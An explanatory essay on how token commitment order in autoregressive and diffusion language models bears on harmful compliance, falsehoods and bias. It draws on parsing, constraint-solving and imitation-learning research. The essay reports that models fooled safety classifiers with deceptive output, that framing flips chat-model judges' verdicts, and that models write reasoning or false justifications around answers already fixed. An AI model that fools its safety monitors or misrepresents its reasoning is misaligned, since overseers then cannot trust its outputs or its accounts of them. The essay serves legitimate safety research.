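# How the Order of a Model's Decisions Affects Whether Its Output Is Harmful

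## What it means for a model to commit to a decision

A language model builds a reply through many small decisions, each of which picks a token (a word or piece of a word) for one place in the text. The model commits to a decision when it makes that token final. The token then becomes part of the context on which every later decision depends. Most language models commit to tokens in reading order and are called left-to-right or autoregressive models. Diffusion language models draft a whole stretch of text at once and settle it over several rounds, so the end of a sentence can become final before its beginning.

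The order of a model's decisions affects safety because an early commitment narrows what can sensibly follow. The harm that safety researchers measure most often is harmful compliance, where a model answers a request it should have declined. A second harm is stating something false. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to a diffusion model and found that in 73.9% of responses it fixed the final answer before most of the reasoning that appears ahead of it in the text. The model then wrote the rest of the reasoning around an answer it could no longer change. The third harm is biased portrayal. In the stories that diffusion models wrote for *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), the first gendered word settled the protagonist's gender in 97 to 99.7% of cases, so whatever rule selected that word also determined the gender.

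### One reply, written twice

Suppose someone asks a model for something harmful and the model replies "I can't help with that." The reply takes six decisions if each word and the full stop count as one token each. Each decision has a position (its place in the sentence), a value (the token that fills it) and a time (the step at which the model commits to it). Whether the reply is a refusal depends mostly on position 2, because changing "can't" to "can" would turn it into an offer of help.

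A left-to-right model starts from the request alone. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at position 1, picks "I" and adds it to the context. It then computes a fresh set of probabilities for position 2, picks "can't", adds that, and carries on to the full stop. The probability of the whole reply is a product with one term per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

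Each term depends on everything to its left and nothing to its right. The model therefore chooses between "can't" and "can" at the second step, before it has generated any of "help with that", and it does not revisit the choice at any later step.

To write six tokens, a masked diffusion model starts with six blanks. In each round, or denoising step, it predicts a token for every blank at once, using the request and any positions it has already filled on either side. It scores the predictions, usually by their probability, and commits the best-scoring ones by filling in their positions. It leaves the others blank for the next round. With three rounds for six positions, it commits two tokens per round.

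In an invented example, the model gives the full stop a probability of 0.97 and "I" 0.93 in round 1, with nothing else above 0.80, and commits those two. In round 2 it gives "with" 0.90, "that" 0.88, "help" 0.83 and "can't" 0.61, so it commits "with" and "that". In round 3 it fills the remaining two positions.

| Token | Position | Step of commitment, left to right | Step of commitment, masked diffusion |
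|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can't | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| help | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| with | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| that | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| . | 6 | 6 | 1 |

A left-to-right model generates words in reading order, so a word's position in the reply is also the step at which it was generated. A diffusion model can generate words in a different order. In this example, it generates the word that makes the reply a refusal in the last round, even though that word is second in the reply. Real models may not behave this way, so researchers have had to measure when refusal words appear.

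*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop compactly. At each step, the model predicts a token for every position, but only a chosen subset of the blank positions takes the predicted tokens, and everything else stays unchanged. The choice of subset determines the order in which positions are filled. The subset's size also matters. In the example above, "can't" and "help" are filled in the same step, so neither prediction takes account of the other. *One Block Ahead* (Shen, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual drawback of faster generation, since the more positions a step accepts, the more it disregards the dependencies among them.

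### Commitment policies and confidence

A commitment policy is the rule that chooses which open decision the model fixes next. A left-to-right model's policy is trivial because it always fixes the next position. In a diffusion model, the policy is a setting of the decoding program, and anyone running the model can change it without retraining. Yeom and colleagues ran the same models under three policies. The first let the model commit to a token at any blank position. The second allowed this only at blanks within a window of 16 positions, starting at the left-most blank. The third had the model complete the text in blocks of 32 positions, from left to right.

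*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a diffusion model that shows where such policies come from. In principle, LLaDA should choose at random which of its new predictions to keep. With three equal steps, it would blank two thirds of them in the first round, half in the second and none in the third. In practice, Nie and colleagues got better results from LLaDA's base version by keeping the predictions with the highest confidence, where confidence is the probability a model assigns to its preferred value for an open decision. Fixing the surest decisions first is an easy-first policy, which has a longer history in research on parsing sentences.

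High confidence does not make a value right, as early results from LLaDA showed. On a test of grade-school arithmetic, replacing random choice with the confidence rule raised the base version's accuracy from 52.3% to 64.7%, but cut the accuracy of the version trained to follow instructions from 72.0% to 12.9%. The training data had padded short answers with end-of-text markers, and the confidence rule filled the reply with far too many of them. Keeping the same weights but changing the commitment policy, so that the model worked through blocks from left to right and applied the confidence rule inside each block, brought accuracy to 73.8%.

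Nie and colleagues use "remasking" to mean returning rejected predictions to blank. The term can mislead, because their procedure gives every filled position a confidence of 1 and so never reconsiders text the model has already written. *MDPO* (2025) identifies the same restriction, that only positions still blank receive a score. In what follows, remasking instead means turning a filled position back into a blank so that the model can decide it again. Standard masked diffusion lacks this step, and Frković, Jazbec and Zhang (2026) point out in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* that this leaves it vulnerable to early sampling mistakes.

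### Refusals, and the judges that count them

A refusal is a reply that declines a request. A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests; the aligned model is the same model after that training. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, Wang and colleagues found that LLaDA's base version gave unsafe answers 86.26% of the time and its aligned version 1.29%. "Aligned" overstates the training, which consisted of 4.5 million example exchanges and no reinforcement learning. Of the aligned version's safe replies on the benchmark, 97.44% followed the pattern of "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". This consistency makes refusals easy to trace through the denoising steps.

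Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. The term applies even when the requests are plain and contain no trick. The scoring is usually automated. Wang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, which is built to classify text as safe or unsafe, and other researchers ask a general chat model to grade the replies.

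Both kinds of judge make mistakes, but in different directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 model outputs. A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 (the share of the outputs it flagged that people also called harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of harmful outputs that it flagged). For every 100 outputs that people called harmful, it flagged about 117, 97 of them correctly. Three chat-model judges had similar or higher precision, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. One judge could therefore report a much lower attack success rate than another for the same outputs.

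In the same comparison, adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text flipped the chat-model judges' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single refusal sentence at the front accounted for much of the effect. The dedicated classifier's verdicts flipped in at most 6.7% of cases. Some safeguards work by getting refusal words into a reply early. If a chat model grades the replies, such a safeguard may lower the measured rate of harmful replies partly by changing how they look.

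Dedicated classifiers can also misjudge outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which models produced deceptive, harmful-sounding output that fooled safety classifiers, and warns that false alarms accumulate when a model generates many candidate replies per request. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with Llama-Guard-3-8B on only 8 of the 11 test conditions for which both had labels. A difference of a few points between two studies with different judges could easily come from the scoring, but the choice of judge is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between LLaDA's two versions.

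### The diffusion models of late 2026

Most of the safety research on diffusion models used LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA, released by Renmin University of China and Ant Group in February 2025, is an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream 7B, from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, followed within months. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports starting with the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, and converting it to diffusion with a further 580 billion tokens. Both models are small, and both exist in base and aligned versions, so researchers can compare the same architecture with and without safety training.

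Google's DiffusionGemma is newer and larger. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced it in *DiffusionGemma* on June 10, 2026 as an experimental model with open weights, and recommended the left-to-right Gemma 4 wherever quality matters most. It has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for each token, and it writes in blocks of 256 tokens that Google calls canvases. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) compares it with LLaDA 2.1 Flash, Nemotron Diffusion and the closed-weight Mercury 2, and reports speeds of roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single graphics processor.

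Whether DiffusionGemma can change a token after accepting it matters for everything said so far about commitment, and the launch announcement is unclear on this. It describes the model as both self-correcting and "locking in correct tokens" on each pass. The technical report gives the procedure. A canvas starts as 256 random tokens, with no blanks. At each step the model predicts every position and ranks them by entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over different tokens, so low entropy means high confidence. It accepts positions from the lowest entropy upwards until their total entropy reaches a small budget. Every other position receives a new random token.

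The next step then predicts all 256 positions again, including those the model had just accepted. If the surrounding text has changed and the model is now less confident in an accepted token, that position can return to noise. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* presents this ability to revise as the remedy for masked diffusion, in which a word stays fixed even if the text around it changes. The steps stop when the average entropy is very low and the model's top choices are the same two steps in a row, or after 48 steps at most; about 12 is typical. The finished canvas then permanently joins the context, where the sampler can no longer revise it, and the next canvas begins.

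By the strict definition, DiffusionGemma commits to all 256 tokens of a canvas at once, and it completes the canvases from left to right. Accepting a token during denoising "binds for one step only", as Shen and colleagues put it. Early steps can still affect the final text, because accepted tokens serve as context for the next step and the model also passes a summary of its previous predictions from each step to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, note that the model can "change its mind" about a token during denoising and that later tokens on the canvas can influence earlier ones. A finding about early commitments in LLaDA or Dream may hold for DiffusionGemma in a weaker form, or not at all, so it needs to be tested there.

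Two questions recur in the research on all of these models. Do early commitments determine whether an answer is safe, or do they mostly reveal what the model was already likely to do? And when changing the order or timing of commitments makes the output safer, do researchers understand why?

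## Deciding the surest parts first in structured prediction

Researchers were testing easy-first policies in structured prediction long before diffusion language models existed. Structured prediction systems predict outputs whose parts depend on each other. A simple case is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb, a determiner and so on. The right label for a word often depends on the labels around it, so a tagger that works in a fixed order has to label some words before it has the most useful evidence.

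### Tagging the easiest word first

Tsuruoka and Tsujii (2005), in *Bidirectional Inference with the Easiest-First Strategy for Tagging Sequence Data*, began with the different ways to break up the probability of a tag sequence. For a three-word sentence o with tags t₁, t₂ and t₃, a left-to-right tagger multiplies

P(t₁ | o) · P(t₂ | t₁, o) · P(t₃ | t₂, o)

so that each tag depends on the sentence and on the tag before it. Another option is to tag the outer words first:

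P(t₁ | o) · P(t₃ | o) · P(t₂ | t₁, t₃, o)

The second version is better when the middle word is the hard one to tag, because the classifier can then use the tags on both sides. A sentence of n words has 2ⁿ⁻¹ such breakdowns. Tsuruoka and Tsujii wrote an algorithm that searches all of them, but it tagged only 34 words per second.

Their shortcut tags the easiest remaining word until every word has a tag. The easiest word is the one whose best tag gets the highest probability from the classifier. This method tagged 2,461 words per second. In a sentence about a company that "had sought increases totaling $80.3 million, or 22%", the tagger labeled the comma first, then the dollar sign, the full stop and "The", and left the verb "sought" until last.

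On the development data, easiest-first tagging got 97.13% of words right, about the same as the exhaustive search (97.12%) and slightly better than left-to-right tagging (96.92%). Tsuruoka and Tsujii also tried always tagging the hardest word next. Accuracy fell to 96.58%, which means about 19% more errors than with easiest-first tagging. This comparison is the most direct evidence that order matters, since the two policies differ only in which word comes next.

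Shen, Satta and Joshi (2007), in *Guided Learning for Bidirectional Sequence Classification*, agreed that a tagger should choose its own order but objected to how easiest-first tagging chose it. In their example, "Agatha found that book interesting", the word "that" could be a determiner or a conjunction, and a left-to-right tagger reaches it before labeling "book". A tagger that chooses its own order can first label "book" as a noun, "interesting" as an adjective and "found" as a past-tense verb, after which "that" is fairly clearly a determiner.

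They objected that easiest-first is only a rule of thumb, because the classifier's training ignores the order in which the tagger will use it. They trained a single scoring function to choose both the word and its label. In training, the tagger takes the highest-scoring action anywhere in the sentence. If the label is wrong, the training algorithm lowers that label's score, raises the right one's, and recomputes the options, so the next action may concern a different word. The training data contains no correct order, so the tagger learns one from these corrections.

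When it carried forward only one candidate, this tagger had an error rate of 2.73% on the test data, against 2.90% for Tsuruoka and Tsujii's. The two systems also used different features, so the order may not explain the whole gap. On the development data, with the same features and training method, the error rate was 2.84% with a free order and 2.94% with a left-to-right order. Order mattered less when the tagger could postpone its final choice by carrying forward three candidates instead of one. The best left-to-right version then came within 0.03 percentage points of the free-order version.

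### Parsing "a brown fox jumped with joy"

Tagging is so accurate that it leaves little room for improvement, but dependency parsing is harder. A dependency parser adds a link, called an arc, between each word and the word it depends on, called its parent. *An Efficient Algorithm for Easy-First Non-Directional Dependency Parsing* (Goldberg and Elhadad, 2010) describes a parser that adds the easiest arcs first, wherever they are in the sentence.

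The parser keeps a list of pieces, which are single words at the start. At each step it scores two possible arcs between every pair of neighbors in the list, one in each direction. It adds the arc with the highest score, which attaches the child to the parent, and removes only the child from the list. Parsing ends when one piece remains.

The worked example is "a brown fox jumped with joy". The last column below shows one correct arc, from "with" to its parent "jumped", through all five steps.

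| Step | Pieces in the list | Arc added | Score of that arc | Score for attaching "with" to "jumped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, brown, fox, jumped, with, joy | "brown" to "fox" | 403 | −152 |
| 2 | a, fox, jumped, with, joy | "a" to "fox" | 314 | −176 |
| 3 | fox, jumped, with, joy | "fox" to "jumped" | 270 | −149 |
| 4 | jumped, with, joy | "joy" to "with" | 186 | −161 |
| 5 | jumped, with | "with" to "jumped" | 430 | 430 |

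The arc from "with" to "jumped" belongs in the finished parse, but it scores badly for four steps because a child leaves the list as soon as the parser attaches it. If the parser attached "with" to "jumped" at step 1, "with" could no longer take "joy" as its child, and "joy" would end up with the wrong parent. Once the parser has attached "joy" to "with", that error is no longer possible, and the score rises to 430. The score for the arc from "fox" to "jumped" likewise rises from −47 to 0 to 270 as the parser attaches "brown" and "a" to "fox".

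The parser learns this timing during training. An arc counts as valid only if it appears in the correct parse and the child already has all its own children. When the parser picks an invalid arc, the training algorithm lowers the weights behind that choice, raises those behind the highest-scoring valid arc, and makes the parser choose again. The algorithm therefore penalizes a correct but premature arc in the same way as a wrong one. The scoring function can distinguish a premature arc from a timely one because its inputs include whether each piece is still a bare word and what its outermost children are.

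Several arcs are often valid at once. At step 1, the parser could also have attached "joy" to "with", an arc that scored 231. The training data doesn't rank valid arcs, so the parser learns its own ranking of which are easier.

Goldberg and Elhadad give two reasons for making easy decisions first. The first is that easy decisions are more often right, so making them early keeps mistakes out of the context that later decisions use. The second is that hard decisions come late, when the parser has more structure to consult. The first reason holds only if higher-scoring decisions are more likely to be right. The second holds only if the early decisions help with the hard ones, and some don't. For example, tagging a comma is easy but gives little help with tagging "sought".

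They tested the parser on *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with hand-checked grammatical structure. They compared it with MALT, a greedy left-to-right parser, and with MST, which searches all possible trees for the one with the best total score.

| Parser | Words attached to the right parent | Root of the sentence correct | Whole sentences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
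| Left-to-right (MALT) | 88.36% | 87.04% | 34.14% |
| Globally optimized (MST) | 90.05% | 93.95% | 34.64% |
| Easy-first | 89.70% | 91.50% | 37.50% |

The easy-first parser got slightly fewer words right than MST but more whole sentences, so its errors were concentrated in fewer sentences. Goldberg and Elhadad's explanation is that it often makes no mistakes in a sentence, but tends to make more after the first. On average, it attached over 60% of a sentence's words correctly before its first error. The same pattern appeared on a second English dataset, where it got 29.43% of sentences entirely right and the other two parsers each got 24.76%.

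These results fit the first reason well but don't isolate it, because the easy-first parser could also use finished structure on both sides of each decision, while MALT could look only two or three words to the right. Later work supports the second reason more directly. *Effective Representation for Easy-First Dependency Parsing* (Li, Cai and Zhao, 2018) kept the easy-first procedure but gave the parser a richer summary of the pieces it had already built. The share of words with the right parent rose from 92.83% to 94.31%. Adding features from two pretrained language models raised it to 95.87%, close to the 96.35% of a globally optimized parser that used one of those models.

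Easy-first parsing can still force a hard decision too soon, because the rules for building the tree override the preference for leaving hard decisions until last. Goldberg and Elhadad's example is "I saw the boy who ate the pizza with my eyes". The parser must attach all of a word's children before attaching that word to its parent, so it has to decide whether "with my eyes" belongs to "the pizza" before it can finish the phrase about the boy. At that point, "saw", the verb that "with my eyes" belongs to, is outside the context the parser can use.

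### The opposite rule in constraint solving

Researchers studying constraint satisfaction arrived at what looks like the opposite policy. In these problems, a solver must assign a value to each variable without breaking any constraint. Haralick and Elliott (1980), in *Increasing Tree Search Efficiency for Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, summed up their advice as "To succeed, try first where you are most likely to fail." In practice, the solver next assigns the variable with the fewest possible values left.

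One of their test problems is to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. On a six-by-six board, each row needs one queen, and the solver chooses its column. Suppose the queens in rows 1, 2 and 3 are in columns A, C and E. Row 4 then has one safe column (B), row 5 has two (B and D) and row 6 has one (D). But queens at B in row 4 and D in row 6 would attack each other, so no solution contains these first three queens. A solver that works row by row places queens in rows 4 and 5 before it finds that row 6 has no safe column. A solver that follows the fail-first rule goes from row 4 straight to row 6, finds no safe column, and backs up without trying row 5.

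Haralick and Elliott argue for the rule by assuming that each remaining value of a variable has the same independent chance q of working. A variable with n values left then fails with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.5, a variable with one value left fails 50% of the time, and a variable with four fails about 6% of the time. Trying the variable most likely to fail before the others keeps the dead-end branches of the search short. Russell and Norvig, in *Variable and value ordering*, an excerpt from their AI textbook, report that the rule sometimes beats a fixed or random order by a factor of 1,000 or more.

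Despite their names, fail-first and easy-first can lead to the same choice. Russell and Norvig give the example of coloring a map of Australia red, green and blue so that no two neighbors match. If Western Australia is red and the Northern Territory is green, South Australia can only be blue. It is both the most constrained region and the surest decision, so both policies would color it next. The policies differ when one variable has two equally likely values and another has ten possible values, one with a probability of 0.95, because fail-first picks the variable with two values and easy-first picks the one with ten.

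Which policy makes sense depends on whether the system can detect a dead end and go back. A constraint solver can do both, so an early failure wastes little work and saves it from exploring a hopeless branch. Greedy parsers and standard masked diffusion models cannot undo the arcs or tokens they have chosen. They also get no clear signal that a partial output has gone wrong, since a bad sentence breaks no explicit rule. Avoiding early errors therefore matters more for these systems than exposing them.

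Fail-first has limits in its own field too. *Failing First*, by Beck, Prosser and Wallace, compared four selection rules, each designed to seek out failure more aggressively than the last. The more aggressive rules consistently reduced the work with a search algorithm that checks more of the consequences of each choice, but not with one that checks fewer.

### From translation to diffusion models

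Confidence ordering came to today's diffusion models from machine translation and image generation. In *Mask-Predict*, Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained a translation model to fill in any set of blanked words. To translate a sentence, the model first predicts every word at once. It then blanks the words with the lowest probabilities, predicts them again from the remaining words, and repeats. With N words and T rounds, it blanks N(T − t)/T words in round t, counting from 0, so it revises fewer words each time.

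One of their examples is a German sentence about the withdrawal of French combat troops. The first round produced "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November." Doubled words are typical when a model predicts every word independently, because it can mix parts of different translations. The model then kept its four surest tokens ("The", "20", "November" and the full stop) and predicted the other eight again, which fixed the grammar. In the last round it blanked four tokens, including "20" and "November", and changed the date to "November 20th".

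On English-to-German translation, the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 18.05 after one round to 25.94 after four and 27.03 after ten. A comparable left-to-right model scored 27.74. The share of repeated words fell from 16.72% after one round to 1.07% after four. Fixing even a few words seems to help the model settle on one translation, which is the second reason the parsing researchers gave.

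Mask-Predict can later blank a word that it predicted confidently in an early round. Ghazvininejad and colleagues noted that the model often blanks early predictions again, because it made them with less information and they tend to have lower probabilities. *MaskGIT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to images. Its model also keeps its most confident tokens in each round, but it never blanks them again because it gives every filled position a confidence of 1.0.

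MaskGIT fills in a 256-token image in about 8 steps, while a sequential model needs 256. With 8 steps, the schedule Chang and colleagues preferred fixes about 4 tokens in the first step and about 50 in the last. They reasoned that the model should need only a few correct predictions at the start and should make those where its confidence is high, which is also the first reason the parsing researchers gave.

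LLaDA inherited both the confidence rule and the fixed score of 1 for filled positions. *Who Gets Unmasked?* traces such rules back to Mask-Predict and MaskGIT and lists the variants now in use. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) groups the three main variants under a shared "easy-first rationale", though they measure confidence differently. In an invented example, position A has three possible tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, while position B has one token at 0.45 and eleven at 0.05 each.

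| Rule | What it measures | Position A | Position B | Filled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Probability of the likeliest token | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Margin | Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 0.05 | 0.40 | B |
| Entropy | Spread of the probabilities (lower is surer) | 0.86 | 2.01 | A |

*Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) notes that researchers use "confidence-based decoding" for two procedures. In one, the model chooses the blank where its most likely token has the highest probability, then samples a token there. In the other, it samples a token at every blank and keeps only the one with the highest probability. The two procedures give the same result if the model always picks its most likely token, but they can differ when it samples.

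*Lookahead Unmasking Elicits Accurate Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that rules that decide the surest parts first consistently outperform a random order. LLaDA's instruction-tuned version is an exception, because its arithmetic accuracy collapsed under the confidence rule.

The main thing lost between parsing and diffusion was the learned order. Goldberg and Elhadad's parser learned to delay an arc that was correct but premature, such as the one between "with" and "jumped". A diffusion model's confidence rule cannot make that distinction, because it uses the probability that a token is correct to decide when to commit to it. Today's rules resemble Tsuruoka and Tsujii's 2005 tagger in this respect, and the objection Shen, Satta and Joshi raised in 2007 applies to them too. *The Confidence Shortcut* describes how standard training blanks positions at random, whereas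 at inference the model faces contexts selected by its own confidence. Guided learning instead trained a tagger on the mistakes it made while following its own order.

The tasks also differ. A tagger or parser receives the whole sentence and only has to label or connect its words. A diffusion model starts with only the prompt, and many different replies may be acceptable. Its early decisions are based on less evidence than a tagger's, and they do more to determine the rest of the output.

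Since 2025, researchers have again trained commitment policies for diffusion models. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, to train policies that matched or beat recent hand-written rules on reasoning and coding tasks. *Where-to-Unmask* (2026) is closer to the parsing work because it uses known correct answers to work out a good order, then trains a separate planner to imitate that order. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) improved on hand-written orders in constraint puzzles, protein sequences, code and general text by using an extra network that added less than 1% to the model's parameters.

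How much a learned order helps depends on the task. In *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025), it helped more on Sudoku than on two sets of mathematics problems. The paper suggests this is partly because a Sudoku policy handles only a few digits, while a policy for written solutions must handle the full vocabulary and had far fewer training examples.

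## How one wrong decision leads to more

Goldberg and Elhadad's parser tended to make more mistakes after its first one. A wrong decision can cause others in two ways. It can make a correct decision impossible under the rules of the task, or it can mislead the system by becoming part of the context for later choices. Lê and Fokkens (2017), in *Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning*, measured both effects in a greedy parser. They use the term "error propagation" only for the second.

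### Blocked decisions and misled decisions

One of their examples is "waves hit stocks themselves on the Big Board". The parser reads words onto a stack, links the top two with an arc, and removes the child from the stack. If it wrongly makes "Board" a child of "Big", "Board" leaves the stack and can no longer become the child of "on" or take "the" as its own child. That one decision causes all three wrong arcs in the finished parse.

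The actual parser made a different mistake. It attached "stocks" to "hit", which is a correct arc, before attaching "themselves" to "stocks". After that, it could no longer give "themselves" its correct parent. It then made "on" a child of "themselves", although it could still have attached "on" to its correct parent, "hit". The parser may have made this second mistake because the premature arc had changed the information it was using.

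To measure blocking, Lê and Fokkens used a dynamic oracle, a program that calculates, at any point in a parse, the smallest number of wrong arcs the finished tree can have. A decision is wrong if it raises that number, and the increase is the number of wrong arcs it makes unavoidable. To measure propagation, they parsed each sentence repeatedly, correcting one more wrong decision each time, until the result was right. If the original parse contained four wrong decisions and three corrections were enough, they counted one decision as a result of propagation.

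They then trained the parser further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it at the end of each parse for every correct arc. One version trained only on the correct sequence of decisions for each sentence. Another trained on eight sequences that the parser sampled itself, including any mistakes. A third also sampled its own sequences but kept the best ones in memory.

| Training | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions due to propagation | Wrong arcs per wrong decision |
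|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5,177 | 1,399 (27.0%) | 1.37 |
| Reinforcement, correct sequences | 4,410 | 1,124 (25.5%) | 1.41 |
| Reinforcement, own sequences | 4,345 | 992 (22.8%) | 1.39 |
| Reinforcement, best of own sequences | 4,476 | 1,035 (23.1%) | 1.37 |

The number of wrong arcs per wrong decision barely changed, because blocking comes from the parser's rules, which training does not alter. Propagated errors fell most when the parser practiced on its own sequences. But reinforcement learning on correct sequences alone removed 275 of them, and practice with mistakes removed at most another 132, so much of the gain came from the new training objective. The counts are approximate because correcting one decision sometimes led the parser to make a new mistake elsewhere.

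Greedy parsers tend to do worse on the decisions they make late, as one would expect if early errors cause later ones. McDonald and Nivre (2007), in *Characterizing the Errors of Data-Driven Dependency Parsing Models*, compared the greedy parser MALT with the globally optimized parser MST on 13 languages. Their overall accuracy was almost identical, at 80.75% for MALT and 80.83% for MST. MALT did better on short sentences, on arcs between nearby words and on arcs far from the root of the tree, which it usually builds early. MST did better on long arcs and on arcs near the root, which MALT builds after it has had more chances to make mistakes. This evidence is indirect, because long arcs are often more ambiguous anyway, and MALT attaches every leftover word to the root, which separately lowers its precision there.

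### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how badly mistakes can compound in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert. At each of T steps, the system sees the current state and picks an action. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Standard training has the same form, since the model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote, but when it answers a question it has to continue its own text.

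Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability e, on average, in the states that the expert reaches. Each step costs between 0 and 1. Write e₁ for the error rate at step 1, e₂ for the rate at step 2, and so on. The chance that the learner's first mistake comes at step t is at most eₜ. After that mistake, the learner may be in a state unlike any in its training data, so in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step. Adding up the possibilities gives

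extra cost ≤ e₁ · T + e₂ · (T − 1) + … + e_T · 1 ≤ T · (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = eT²

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, a learner whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would make 0.1 mistakes per sequence on average. The bound allows a cost of 10, which is 100 times as much.

The sum also shows why the timing of mistakes matters, even when the average error rate is fixed at 0.001. In the worst case, the expected loss is 10 if all the risk is at step 1, because the learner fails there 10% of the time and then incurs a loss at all 100 steps. It is about 5 if the risk is the same at every step, and 0.1 if all the risk is at step 100.

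*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a better bound for cases where an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. If the learner's error rate is e in the states it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, then the extra cost is at most uTe. In the example, the bound would be 0.3 if u were 3. If no one could undo a mistake, u could be as large as T, and the bound would be 10 again. Training a learner on the states that follow its own mistakes therefore improves the guarantee only when it is possible to recover from those mistakes.

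### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers. A controller that copied a person's steering did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about how to recover. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a controller that copied a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached them, so its demonstrations did not show what to do when stuck.

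Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects that missing data. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert gives the correct action for every state the learner reaches. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, retrains the learner on the whole set, and repeats the process. In the kart game, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. A learner trained with SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

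SEARN, an older algorithm for structured prediction, starts with the expert making every decision. In each round it trains a new classifier on the states that the current policy reaches, then adds the classifier to the policy and reduces the expert's share. It scores each action by estimating the loss that would result from completing the sequence after that action. The final system chooses at random among classifiers from different rounds. Ross and colleagues objected that some of those classifiers are worse than others, and DAgger returns a single classifier.

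In parsing, the expert is a program called an oracle. A traditional, or static, oracle supplies one correct sequence of actions per sentence, so the parser never trains on a state that follows a mistake. The dynamic oracle that Lê and Fokkens used to count errors can also supply the best remaining actions after a mistake. But they note that researchers have to develop a new dynamic oracle for each type of parser, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a score for the finished parse.

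DAgger's guarantee requires an expert to label whatever states the learner gets into, and a set of possible policies that includes one that does well on all the data the rounds produce. The learning method must also have "no regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues prove their result for strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, but neural networks do not generally have such losses. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the guarantee covers the best policy from all the rounds, which may not be the last. For language models, providing the expert takes the most work, because someone or something has to supply a good continuation for any partly wrong text the model might write.

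### When the growth is not quadratic

The quadratic bound assumes that e stays fixed as T increases, which theorists have since shown can be too pessimistic. Let δ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a sequence. The extra loss is at most δT, which reaches eT² only if δ is as large as eT. But a longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, so e may fall as T grows.

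In the simplest case, the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner uses the same weights at every step, can represent the expert's behavior exactly, and trains with log loss, the usual objective for language models. The bound on δ then depends on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the set of policies, but not on the sequence length T. If δ stays at 0.1, doubling T from 100 to 200 steps raises the worst-case total penalty from 10 to 20. If e stayed at 0.001 instead, the worst case would rise to 40. If the total penalty for a sequence is at most 1, as when only the final answer counts, it need not grow with length.

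This protection depends on the learner being able to match the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot. It relies on interactive training, in which the learner acts during training and so learns from the states it will face. Neither bound determines how a particular language model behaves after a mistake, so researchers have had to test this directly.

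### False answers followed by false justifications

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence, using three new sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often got wrong. The models would state a wrong answer and then give an explanation with at least one false claim. Yet ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%. The models therefore produced most of the false claims to support an answer they had already given, not because they lacked the knowledge.

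*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this snowballing to associations that a model learns in training. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context makes further false output more likely, just as a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely.

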